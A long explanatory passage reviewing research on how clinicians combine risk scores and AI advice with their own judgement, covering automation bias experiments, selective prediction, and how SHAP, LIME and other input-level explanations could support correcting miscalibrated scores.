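A higher score increased the chance of an investigation about as much for Black children as for others, and the tool's introduction did not change how race or neighbourhood affected decisions. The analysis therefore does not support the conclusion that workers distrusted the score for Black and poor families and discounted it. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the gaps were smaller because workers also used information other than the score.

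The researchers could not observe how much danger each child was in, so a smaller gap may not be a more accurate one. They also could not establish whether workers overrode wrong scores more often for one group than for another. Their statistical model allowed for such a difference, but they did not report the estimates because there were too few cases to make them meaningful.

### What emergency doctors know beyond a bleeding score

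Doctors in an emergency department can also have information that a score lacks. The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine inputs, including whether the patient has liver disease, to estimate how likely a patient with acute gastrointestinal bleeding is to need treatment in hospital. A doctor who examines the patient may notice, for instance, that someone with reassuring test results looks very unwell.

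*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a way to test whether this kind of information improves doctors' decisions. The test compares pairs of patients who have identical values for all nine inputs, but where the doctor admitted one and sent the other home. Any formula that uses only these inputs must give both patients the same score. If the doctor also has no other information, a patient who later has an adverse outcome is equally likely to be the one admitted or the one sent home. If the admitted patients had adverse outcomes more often across many such pairs, the doctors must be using information that the inputs do not contain. Researchers can run this test without knowing what that information is.

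Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied this reasoning to patients at a large academic hospital system. They sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups with identical inputs and found that, on average, the doctors' decisions matched the adverse outcomes within each group. They then formed larger groups by combining patients with the same total score. The doctors' decisions still predicted adverse outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below 2, the recommended threshold for admission.

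This is strong evidence that doctors know something useful about patients who have the same inputs to the score. However, hospital records may omit some bad outcomes among patients whom doctors sent home, which would make the doctors' decisions look better informed than they were. Most of the 669 groups also contained only a handful of patients, so the researchers could not say for which combinations of inputs a doctor's opinion helps most.

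The result also does not mean that doctors should override the score whenever they disagree with it. Suppose that 100 patients have identical inputs and two of them have a dangerous bleed. A doctor admits 50 patients, including those two. The doctor's decisions are informative, since 4% of the admitted patients and none of the others have a dangerous bleed. But the doctor has also admitted 48 people who did not need it, or 24 for each bleed caught. According to *Auditing for Human Expertise*, real doctors also avoid missing serious cases by admitting a significant share of patients who turn out not to need it. Alur and colleagues found that risk scores were highly competitive with the doctors overall, even though the doctors had information that the scores lacked.

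The study shows that doctors have something to contribute when they depart from a score. It used ordinary admission decisions and did not record what doctors thought of the score, so it does not show how they respond to one they distrust.

### Doctors who departed from a stroke guideline

Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the heart's rhythm, raises the risk of stroke. Blood thinners such as warfarin lower that risk but can cause dangerous bleeding. The CHADS2 score helps doctors decide whom to treat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. From 2006, US guidelines recommended blood thinners for patients with two or more points, while those with fewer could often take aspirin instead.

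Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They took the first mention of the score in each doctor's notes as the date the doctor began using the guideline. After that date, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points for high-scoring ones, but these doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

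To judge the departures, the researchers estimated how much each veteran stood to gain from treatment. They used machine learning on data from eight randomised trials to find how the benefit varied with patients' characteristics. By this measure, the doctors chose patients about as well as random selection would have. They treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 56.3% of those strokes, which is about 28 more a year per 10,000 patients than the doctors prevented.

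The doctors might still have had good reasons that the trial data could not capture. To check, the researchers added records of falls, frailty, previous bleeding and other illnesses to their analysis, but these explained little of the variation in who received treatment. They concluded in 2022 that most departures were mistakes and that stricter adherence would prevent many strokes.

By 2025, the same team had reached a very different conclusion. Their 2022 estimates assumed that blood thinners raised the risk of bleeding by the same amount for everyone, because the trials were too small to show how this harm varied. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) points out that the veterans had a higher underlying risk of bleeding than the trial participants (5.0% against 2.7%), and that the veterans who stood to gain most from treatment also tended to have the highest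 bleeding risk. The doctors appeared to take bleeding risk into account, which the CHADS2 score does not.

The researchers therefore compared two assumptions about the harm from treatment. If it is unrelated to the benefit, none of the doctors in their simulation did better than the CHADS2 score. If it is proportional to a patient's underlying bleeding risk, more than 90% of them did, and following the guideline strictly could be worse than choosing patients at random. It is not yet known which assumption is closer to the truth.

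The same prescriptions can look like careless errors or sensible overrides, depending on the harm from bleeding, which nobody has measured well. The CHADS2 score may predict strokes accurately but still be a poor guide to treatment because it leaves out bleeding. Similarly, the care management algorithm predicted costs accurately but was a poor guide to illness.

Doctors may not have given bleeding the right weight, though. Abaluck and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by Gross and colleagues in which doctors estimated the rate of brain bleeding from warfarin at more than ten times the rate found in research. The doctors may have been right that the score missed something important, what Meehl called a "broken leg", but badly wrong about its size. They would then still have needed to work out how far to adjust the prediction.

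### Radiologists who had both an AI prediction and the patient's history

Abaluck and colleagues had to infer what doctors knew from their decisions, but an experiment can control what information each doctor receives. Radiologists normally see some of a patient's clinical history along with the image, while an AI system may have only the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked professional radiologists to assess cases with an AI prediction, the clinical history, both or neither. If radiologists combine information well, each addition should improve their assessments.

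The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI predictions made no difference on average. The experiment tested an older AI system. According to the trial registration by Agarwal (2023), in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, that part of the research took place in the first five months of 2022. A newer system might make better predictions, but radiologists would still have to combine them with their own judgement, and the experiment found that they had trouble doing this.

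Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. Radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight, and they treated each prediction as independent of what they already knew. To see why the second error matters, suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia (odds of 1 to 4) before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds, so the chance rises to 43%. The AI then gives a result that would also triple the odds on its own.

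If the AI result reflects the same shadow the radiologist saw, it adds nothing, and her estimate should stay at 43%. If it reflects something unrelated that she missed, the odds should triple again, which gives 69%. A radiologist who discounts the AI result and also ignores whether it overlaps with what she saw might multiply the odds by only 1.5 in both cases and arrive at 53%. That is too high in the first case and too low in the second, so telling her to trust the AI more would improve the second estimate but make the first worse. A doctor who counts a patient's homelessness twice is also ignoring the overlap between the score and what the doctor already knows.

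In the radiology experiment, the clinical history gave radiologists useful information that the AI lacked, as the doctor's impression did in the bleeding study, but radiologists made errors when combining it with the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to have a radiologist work with AI assistance. Alur and colleagues propose a less drastic division, in which a hospital identifies groups of patients for whom doctors' judgements improve on the score alone, and asks for a doctor's opinion only in those groups.

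Both proposals take some of the weighing away from the individual clinician, but neither would be easy to apply when only the clinician knows the patient's relevant circumstances. The clinician then has to decide how much to adjust the score, and needs to know how much it already reflects those circumstances.

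## Experiments with wrong advice, with and without a warning

Clinicians have to realise that a score is wrong before they can discount it. The VBAC calculator had a visible field for race, and the hotline workers in Allegheny County could open family records that contradicted the faulty scores. Without such a clue, a doctor has no reason to treat a score that is 10 points too low differently from an accurate one, however willing she is to override scores.

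A doctor can learn from a warning that a score is wrong, or suspect it when the score conflicts with what she knows about the patient, though the conflict may also mean that she is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people may follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of an error, or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A clearer display might help people who overlook the signs, but not those who trust the system's judgement over their own, because they may have seen the signs and deferred anyway.

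Researchers study how clinicians respond to wrong advice by deliberately giving it to them, often more frequently than a working tool would. This should make the errors easier to notice.

### Doubting the source without catching the errors

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

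Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI system, but their diagnoses were about as accurate whichever label they saw. There was no sign that this distrust reduced the benefit of accurate AI advice or the harm from wrong AI advice.

The radiologists rated wrong advice lower than accurate advice, so they must have noticed some of the problems. Even so, only 28% rejected both wrong suggestions, and another 28% made the wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% were wrong both times. Every doctor received advice on every case, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes without it. Doctors who overlook an abnormality see nothing to contradict the advice, and wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays where the abnormality was in a place they often overlook, such as behind the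 heart.

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong rating from an AI system. Wrong ratings reduced the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the ratings were correct, so a hospital could not have used its radiologists' normal accuracy to predict who would catch the errors.

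Doctors also judge advice by the evidence that comes with it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six doctors answered each question alone, then saw the system's answer, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

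In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the large difference suggests that physicians resist wrong advice much better when something about it looks wrong. A miscalibrated risk score usually doesn't look wrong, since a physician can't tell from a score of 16% alone that it should be 24%.

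### Doctors who could have learned from outcomes

Doctors may notice an error over many patients that they would miss in one. The cardiologists who grew confident in the HeartMate 3 score had seen few outcomes by then, but the doctors in two recent experiments learned each outcome immediately.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients. A label, supposedly from an AI system, described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each one, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

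The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled as having low sensitivity. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference in percentage points between the recovery rates with and without the drug. At these treatment rates, for every 30 patients in each group, about 10 fewer received the drug in the low-sensitivity group, and about 5 fewer recovered as a result.

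The doctors' own treatment choices could make the wrong labels look correct. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. A doctor could detect the error only by comparing the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate in both groups. This comparison is much harder in ordinary practice. If a low VBAC score leads a woman to have a caesarean, nobody finds out whether a vaginal birth would have succeeded.

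In the second experiment, another 118 doctors treated patients with a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the totals no longer supported the labels. The doctors still gave the drug to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, when the correct rating was 0. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of causality. When doctors treat many patients and most recover, they tend to credit the drug, even if untreated patients recover just as often.

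In the first experiment, doctors also rated how reliable they thought the labels were. Those who gave lower ratings had followed the labels about as much as everyone else, and general attitudes towards AI made no clear difference either. Attitudes may matter more in other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which those who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions. People were also less likely to correct them when doing so took extra effort.

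It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the labels at first, because they had no other information about each patient. Sixty patients also provide noisy evidence, and someone who starts out believing a label should keep some of that belief when the evidence is weak. The researchers never suggested that the system might be unreliable, and they think doctors would probably have paid more attention to the outcomes if told the system was experimental. Real doctors would also know far more about their patients. But the second group overestimated a useless drug by so much that noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

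### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

The sensitivity labels were unrelated to race or any other social characteristic, but Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested advice that was biased against particular groups in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise, and showed each of them eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

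The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American or White, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. To produce biased advice, they further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short example sentences. The resulting model was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. A second model suggested this equally often for all groups.

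Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as that, according to the model, they should call for police help. Others received a description, in which the model either flagged the call for risk of violence or did not. A control group received no advice. The table gives the results for clinicians as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The last column compares calls for which the model suggested the police or showed a flag with calls for which it did neither.

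| Advice | Police for African-American men, compared with White men | Police for Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | Police when the model suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Without advice, clinicians showed no detectable bias against either group, but biased instructions introduced bias. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The participants without clinical expertise responded similarly, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72.

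The clinicians followed biased instructions about as strongly as unbiased ones (2.82 against 2.74), so they apparently did not notice the bias. They had little chance to, because each participant saw eight different emergencies. A suggestion to call the police for an African-American man looks biased only if the reader knows what the model would have suggested for a White man in the same state. Doctors who see one patient's risk score also lack this comparison.

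The flags seem to have worked better. Clinicians paid some attention to flags from the unbiased model and none, on average, to flags from the biased one. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have done this without noticing that race was involved, because the biased model suggested the police more often overall and this may have seemed unreasonable. By ignoring the biased model's flags instead of correcting for the bias, clinicians also lost any useful information the flags contained.

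The trial's evidence that flags prevent racial bias is weaker than its evidence that flags have less influence than instructions. For African-American men, the 95% confidence intervals for biased instructions (1.06 to 2.25) and biased flags (0.76 to 1.65) overlap considerably. Adam told MIT News that the harm from biased models can be limited, "though not necessarily eliminated", by presenting the advice differently. The summaries also stated each man's race, which may have put participants on their guard and hidden biases they would show elsewhere.

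Adam and colleagues compare risk scores to flags, because both describe a risk without recommending an action. However, organisations often attach an action to a score, as some practices did with their VBAC cutoffs, so the clinician receives an instruction even if the screen shows only a percentage.

### Accurate advice for different patients

Doctors could also create a disparity by following good advice more readily for some patients than for others. In the chest pain trial described earlier, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, doctors answered four questions and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4. Average scores rose by about 18 percentage points in both groups, from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the White man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

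This is mildly reassuring, but with only 25 doctors in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. A researcher also watched the doctors over video, which may have encouraged them to be even-handed. The advice was generally helpful and the researchers had not made it biased, so the trial did not test whether doctors would notice advice that was worse for one of the two patients.

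### When the system withholds a prediction

If clinicians cannot spot wrong predictions, a system could hide the ones most likely to be wrong, which developers call selective prediction. Developers have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would have without any AI system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. In a 2023 trial of image explanations, the team had already found that wrong predictions could lead clinicians to wrong diagnoses.

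The clinicians assessed cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can each cause this condition, and a patient may have several of them or none. For each disease, the clinician estimated how likely it was to be contributing and decided whether to give the standard treatment. Each clinician first completed three cases without AI. In the next six, a model gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the disease was likely.

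Three of these six cases included at least one wrong prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Before they could continue, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that the message gave no indication about the disease and that they should make their own assessment.

The table shows how clinicians did on the predictions that were wrong or withheld, compared with similar decisions made without AI.

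| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, when the disease was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, when the disease was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Showing wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and withholding them recovered most of the loss. But with the wrong predictions withheld, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more diseases than they had without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant. In a revised version of the paper, which focuses on treatment, the problem was most pronounced among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice.

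In acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. Two systems with nearly the same diagnostic accuracy could therefore affect patients quite differently.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons for the change. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. They may also have focused on the predictions they could see. Suppose a patient has both pneumonia and heart failure, and the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure. Pneumonia seems to explain the breathlessness, so the clinician prescribes only antibiotics. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, and may have reasoned differently about them. The trial didn't test which of these explanations is right.

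Every clinician completed the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison between working with and without AI. Random assignment makes the comparison between showing and withholding wrong predictions more reliable. The trial also gave selective prediction an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide some useful ones.

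### Why abstention is not the same as distrust

A hospital that discovers a score is unreliable for a subgroup might tell clinicians to disregard it for those patients. The trial suggests that clinicians would not then decide as they would have without a score, and that the message itself can affect their decisions. Participants were clearly told to make their own assessment and had shown that they understood, but they still treated less often when treatment was needed.

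However, the clinicians in the trial had no reason to distrust the scores they saw, and never saw the ones that the system withheld. Once a doctor has read a score she distrusts, it may influence her even if she tries to ignore it, much as AI advice still affected the radiologists who thought less of it. Selective prediction avoids this problem by withholding the score.

A doctor who distrusts a risk score may still be able to correct it if she can see it and knows how it errs. If she sees only a message that the model defers, she doesn't learn the score or whether it is likely to be too high or too low, so she has nothing to correct.

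The trial withheld individual predictions that were known to be wrong, whereas a rule for a subgroup would withhold every member's score, including scores that would have led to the right decision. If a hospital hid a score for Black patients because it was miscalibrated for them, and clinicians responded as they did in the trial, all the additional missed treatments would be among Black patients. A warning that gave the direction and rough size of the error would at least let clinicians try to correct for it, but none of these experiments tested such a warning.

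## How input-level explanations are computed and how they could support a correction

An input-level explanation shows how much each input raised or lowered one patient's prediction, usually as a set of bars. This may help a clinician work out which way the score errs and by how much. If she knows that one input is misleading for this patient, she could subtract the amount its bar shows from the score. Whether this gives a better estimate depends on what the bars measure.

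### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

In 1951, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a method for dividing a team's gains fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to predictions under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the inputs as the team members and divides among them the gap between the patient's prediction and the base value, the average prediction for someone about whom the model has no information.

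Imagine revealing a patient's inputs to the model one at a time. The expected prediction changes at each step, and the size of the change can depend on which inputs came earlier. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders. For input *i*, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

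*N* is the set of all inputs and *M* is the number of inputs. *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and the sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The term *f*ₓ(*S*) is the expected prediction given only the patient's values for the inputs in *S*, so the square brackets contain the change from adding *i*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when *S* contains one input, and 1/3 when *S* contains two.

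The contributions and the base value always add up to the model's prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values have this property along with two others: a missing input gets no contribution, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. These properties concern only the model, so an explanation can satisfy all of them even when the prediction is wrong.

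Computing the formula directly is rarely practical, because 55 inputs form about 36 million billion groups. Most models also can't make a prediction with some inputs blank, so SHAP fills the blanks with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. To save time, developers can randomly sample the orders in which inputs can be added, or use Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP switches groups of inputs on and off, records the predictions and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. For models made of decision trees, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a faster method that computes the values exactly. It explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

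### The baseline patient

An input's contribution is always measured relative to someone else, such as the average patient. Many risk models add up their inputs in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome. In these models, if the inputs are unrelated to each other, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose each emergency visit adds 0.3 to the log-odds, and the average patient has made one visit. The Shapley value for visits is then +0.9 for a patient with four visits and −0.3 for a patient with none.

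The contribution assigned to each input depends on the comparison group. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes a 67-year-old man with a high predicted risk of death. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex are the main reasons for the prediction. But a doctor already knows that he is older than most people, and is more likely to compare him with other men over 60. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), an explanation that uses this baseline shows what matters relative to other older men, rather than what matters for older men relative to everyone.

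A patient record seldom has an obvious baseline. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that the choice of zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the explanation. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) also objects to comparing patients with a mean prediction, because an average may not describe any real patient.

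Developers must also decide whether to fill the blanks with values from all patients or only from those who resemble this patient on the inputs already revealed. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds that this choice greatly affects the results when inputs are strongly correlated, as illness and emergency visits may be.

### Other kinds of explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of a patient's record and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The weights in the formula are the explanation. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a doctor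 can use prior knowledge to accept or reject such a prediction. Correcting a prediction takes more information than accepting or rejecting it, and LIME's weights are less suited to correction because they do not always add up to the model's prediction.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method changes all the inputs together in small steps, from a baseline to the patient's values, and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each input along the way. The inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the predictions for the baseline and the patient, as Shapley values do, but the two methods can divide that difference among the inputs differently.

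*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, that the model scores near zero. Medical records have no equivalent of a black image. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, used the median of 100 randomly chosen training cases as the baseline to explain a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

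A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. A prediction usually has many counterfactuals, and most methods look for a small change. The method Brown and colleagues used changed one patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen supply at once to bring the patient below the 95th percentile of risk. A doctor who doubted only the heart rate would not learn from this how much the heart rate affected the score.

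Rule-based explanations list conditions that are enough to produce a model's result, almost regardless of the other inputs. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin call these rules anchors. Their method builds a rule one condition at a time, testing it on sampled records, until the model gives the same result for a chosen share, such as 95%, of the records that meet the rule. In a user study in *Anchors* (2018), the rules helped people predict a model's results for new cases.

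A rule can also show a doctor that a correction is unnecessary. One of the rules in the study by Brown and colleagues combined high values for lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues), oxygen supply, breathing rate and heart rate. While those four values stayed high, changes to the other inputs were unlikely to bring the patient below the 95th percentile, so a doctor who doubted one of the other inputs could leave the classification alone.

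### Taking away a misleading contribution

Suppose a model adds up its inputs' contributions in log-odds, starting from a base value of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. The table adds one patient's contributions one at a time.

| | Contribution | Total log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | – | −2.2 | 10% |
| Age | +0.2 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Lactate | +0.4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Emergency visits | +0.9 | −0.7 | 33% |

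The doctor knows that this patient is homeless and came to the emergency department for shelter, not because of illness. She subtracts the 0.9 for emergency visits, which leaves log-odds of −1.6, or a risk of 17%. If treatment is appropriate above 20%, the correction changes her decision. The corrected score still includes the contributions from the patient's age and lactate.

This works because the model is additive. Emergency visits contribute 0.9 regardless of the patient's age and lactate, so the doctor can subtract that amount without changing what the other inputs contribute.

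The doctor also has to assume that the visits are entirely misleading for this patient. Homeless patients may be at higher risk for reasons that are not among the model's inputs, such as untreated illness or exposure to cold. If so, part of the weight on emergency visits may reflect the effects of homelessness, and removing all of it would make the estimate too low.

The effect of removing a bar also depends on the baseline. With a weight of 0.3 per visit and an average of one visit, removing the bar for four visits treats the patient as if he had made one, which gives a risk of 17%. That is reasonable if the doctor considers the number of visits uninformative. But if she knows that he would have made no visits for illness, she might enter zero instead, which would make the contribution −0.3 and the risk 13%. The explanation doesn't help her choose between the two.

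To make any of these corrections, she also needs the bars to be in log-odds. Many people are unfamiliar with log-odds, so a developer might prefer to show percentage points, but the model is not additive in percentage points. Compared with a baseline patient at 10%, the Shapley value for emergency visits is about 14 points. Subtracting it from 33% gives 19%, but the correct answer is 17%.

Some displays don't give doctors a number they can subtract from the predicted risk. Brown and colleagues rescaled each input's contribution, so one bar showed that a patient's oxygen supply 25.8 hours after admission raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input did. A doctor can see from this that the reading was important, but she can't subtract 4.5 standard deviations from a risk. The display also showed only five to seven of the model's 55 inputs, so the one she doubted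 might have been missing.

### When inputs work together

Now suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for a patient with neither frequent emergency visits nor a prescription for sedatives, 10% for a patient with only one of the two, and 30% for a patient with both. For the patient with both, the visits add nothing in the half of possible orders where they come first, and 20 points in the half where they come second. Their Shapley value is the average, 10 points, and the value for sedatives is the same.

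If the doctor knows that the visits were for shelter and subtracts their 10 points, she gets 20%. But the model predicts 10% for the same patient without frequent visits. Her figure is too high, even though she identified the misleading input correctly, because the other half of the combined effect is in the bar for sedatives.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed SHAP interaction values, which separate an input's effect on its own from its effect in combination with each of the other inputs. The table shows what the doctor would learn from several kinds of explanation.

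| Explanation | What it shows | Estimated risk without the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 10 points for visits and 10 for sedatives | 20% |
| SHAP interaction values | 0 points for each alone and 20 for the pair | 10% |
| A counterfactual that changes only the visits | Risk would be 10% with few visits | 10% |
| Rule | Risk is high when both are present | No estimate |

Interaction values work well with two inputs, but 55 inputs form 1,485 pairs, and larger combinations can matter as well.

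In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a decision tree gives a risk score of 80 to people with both fever and cough and about 0 to everyone else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20. Someone with both symptoms is therefore 60 points above average, and each symptom gets 30 of those points. When the researchers asked 34 people online to divide the 60 points between the symptoms, an even split was the most popular answer.

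But the participants were judging how to share credit, while a doctor correcting the score needs to know what the model would predict if the cough input were different. Subtracting the 30 points for cough leaves 50, but the model's expected prediction is 40 if nobody knows whether the patient has a cough, and about 0 if the patient does not have one.

Combined effects seem common in health data, though they do not always matter much. Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, predicted falls and related injuries among 245,614 patients in south-east Scotland. They started with an additive model of 58 inputs and used SHAP to identify 221 pairs whose effects might depend on each other. Adding these combined effects to the model raised its C-index from 0.805 to 0.811, where 0.5 means it ranks patients no better than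 chance and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

The original model therefore ranked patients almost as well without any combined effects, although it may have been less accurate for particular patients. If other outcomes follow the same pattern, a hospital that wants clinicians to adjust scores could use an additive model and lose little accuracy, and the bars would be exact in log-odds.

A risk tool could also let clinicians change an input and rerun the model, as some obstetricians did with the VBAC calculator. This gives the model's actual output for the changed inputs without assuming additivity, but the clinician has to know what value to enter.

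### What a display shows about each kind of error

A score may be wrong for a subgroup because the model includes a term for the group, an input is badly measured, relevant context is missing, or the outcome it predicts was badly chosen. Bars showing each input's contribution to the score are more useful for some of these errors than for others.

If a score includes race, an explanation can show race as a separate bar, which would alert a clinician who did not know that the score used it. The size of the bar depends on the baseline. In the example from Kimani, including race and ethnicity lowered a woman's predicted chance of a successful vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) from 64.5% to 48.2%, or by about 0.67 in log-odds. If the explanation compares her with a population in which a quarter of women have the same term in their scores, the base value already includes a quarter of the effect.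 Her bar is then only −0.5, and removing it raises her prediction to 61% rather than 64.5%. If the baseline contained only women of her own race and ethnicity, she would have no bar for it, even though the term had lowered her prediction by 16 percentage points.

A bar can also be small because two large effects cancel out. The colorectal cancer model that Zink and colleagues built allows the effect of family history to differ by race. For a Black patient with a reported family history, compared with a White patient without one, their odds ratios give a Shapley value for race of about +0.04 in log-odds. Entering the same patient as White would raise the predicted odds of cancer by 29%, even though the small Shapley value suggests that race hardly matters. A clinician also can't tell from the bar whether the race term makes the prediction better or worse.

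**Badly measured inputs.** The model and the explanation both use the recorded value, even when it is wrong. For example, some families under-report their child's symptoms of inflammatory bowel disease. Suppose each symptom point adds 0.3 to the log-odds of a flare-up and the average child has 4 points. If a family reports 2 points when the true number is 7, the explanation shows a bar of −0.6 for symptoms, which wrongly suggests that they lower the child's risk.

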